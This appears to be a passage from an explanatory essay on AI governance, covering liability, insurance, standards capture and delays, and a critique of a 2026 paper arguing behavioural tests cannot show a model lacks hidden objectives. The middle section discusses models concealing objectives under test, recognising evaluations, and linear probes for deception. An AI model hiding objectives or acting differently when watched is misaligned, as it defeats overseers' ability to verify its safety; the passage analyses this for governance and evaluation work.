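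Liability can change a company's decisions. Suppose a sensor fault injures one patient a year for every 10,000 pumps, and the average compensation is €500,000. The expected cost is €50 per pump each year, so a €20 yearly sensor check that prevents the injuries saves the company money. But if only a third of the victims claim compensation, the expected cost falls to about €17, and the check costs more than it saves.

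The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a borrower wrongly rejected by a credit model would have to rely on other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue for other harm caused by AI. Liability also deters less when the possible harm is much greater than the company's assets, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

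Insurance can pay victims when the company responsible can't. It can also improve safety if the insurer inspects what it covers. In the 19th century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company in Connecticut sold insurance together with regular boiler inspections. In Britain, when a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, so they don't have to wait while companies argue about whose software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

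Insurers need records of past losses to set a fair price, and they avoid risks that could produce thousands of claims at once, as one faulty update to a widely used AI model could. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance contracts, introduced optional clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If insurers exclude a risk instead of pricing it, companies lose the cover and the inspections that come with it.

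### Claims that behavioural tests can't support

The remaining instruments depend on evidence, and for some properties of AI systems the evidence may not exist. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue as follows:

1. Recent laws require evidence that AI models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control.
2. Companies and evaluators mostly rely on behavioural tests, which show only what a model does during the test.
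3. A model that hides an objective while under test produces the same results as a model without one.
4. Such tests therefore can't support the claims that the laws require.

They accept that behavioural tests are good enough for narrower properties, such as bias or the presence of a particular ability.

The first step in Seth and Sankarapu's argument is the weakest. They list 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the legal text. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign it must judge risks such as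 loss of control to be acceptable before they release a model. Most of these rules therefore require a careful process, and people may mistake the resulting documents for proof of safety. Seth and Sankarapu are right to want laws that state plainly what each kind of evidence can establish.

The third step is sound for a model that always recognises a test, and Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models did distinguish tests from real use. But a model that sometimes fails to recognise a test can reveal a hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a set of tests would expose such a model 60% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. If the model recognises every test, the chance stays at 10%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how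 well the model recognises them.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple formula used to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes flagged 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to run such probes.

The proposed trial would not close the gap, though. It covers only claims about behaviour that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", so it excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The trial could still show whether independent evaluators can reproduce evidence for the claims it does cover. If they can't, Seth and Sankarapu say, laws should demand less ambitious claims.

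A runtime guard is another way to prevent some harms, because a limit on what the system can do holds whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as a complement, since they concern a different question. That question may well be more useful to a regulator deciding whether an agent may handle payments.

### When governance fails

Governance can also fail through capture, when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission which organisations the experts writing AI standards belonged to, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this. The group later complained to the EU Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the standards committee, and the Commission can refuse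 to cite a finished standard, but it can't dictate the technical content. None of this proves capture, and much of the necessary expertise is in companies. But outsiders can't judge the balance of interests without knowing who the experts work for, and publishing their employers would take little effort.

The rules have also been delayed. The standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, and the duties for credit scoring will now apply 16 months later than planned. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the next version. Companies will get standards sooner, but possibly with known faults.

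The delay has a side effect on safety, because as long as a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates and its design doesn't change significantly, it doesn't have to meet the new duties and the company can sell more copies. A company with an old credit model may therefore put off an improvement that would make all the duties apply to it at once. Regulators could reduce this problem by exempting changes that only correct a safety fault.

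Even when strict rules work as intended, they can keep safer equipment out of use. An angle-of-attack indicator helps a pilot see that the wings are about to lose lift, a common cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft. Few small aircraft had one, partly because certification made the devices expensive. In 2014 the FAA let manufacturers get approval by certifying in a letter that their indicators met an industry standard. The indicators could only supplement existing instruments, so a pilot whose indicator failed would still have the airspeed display and the stall warning.
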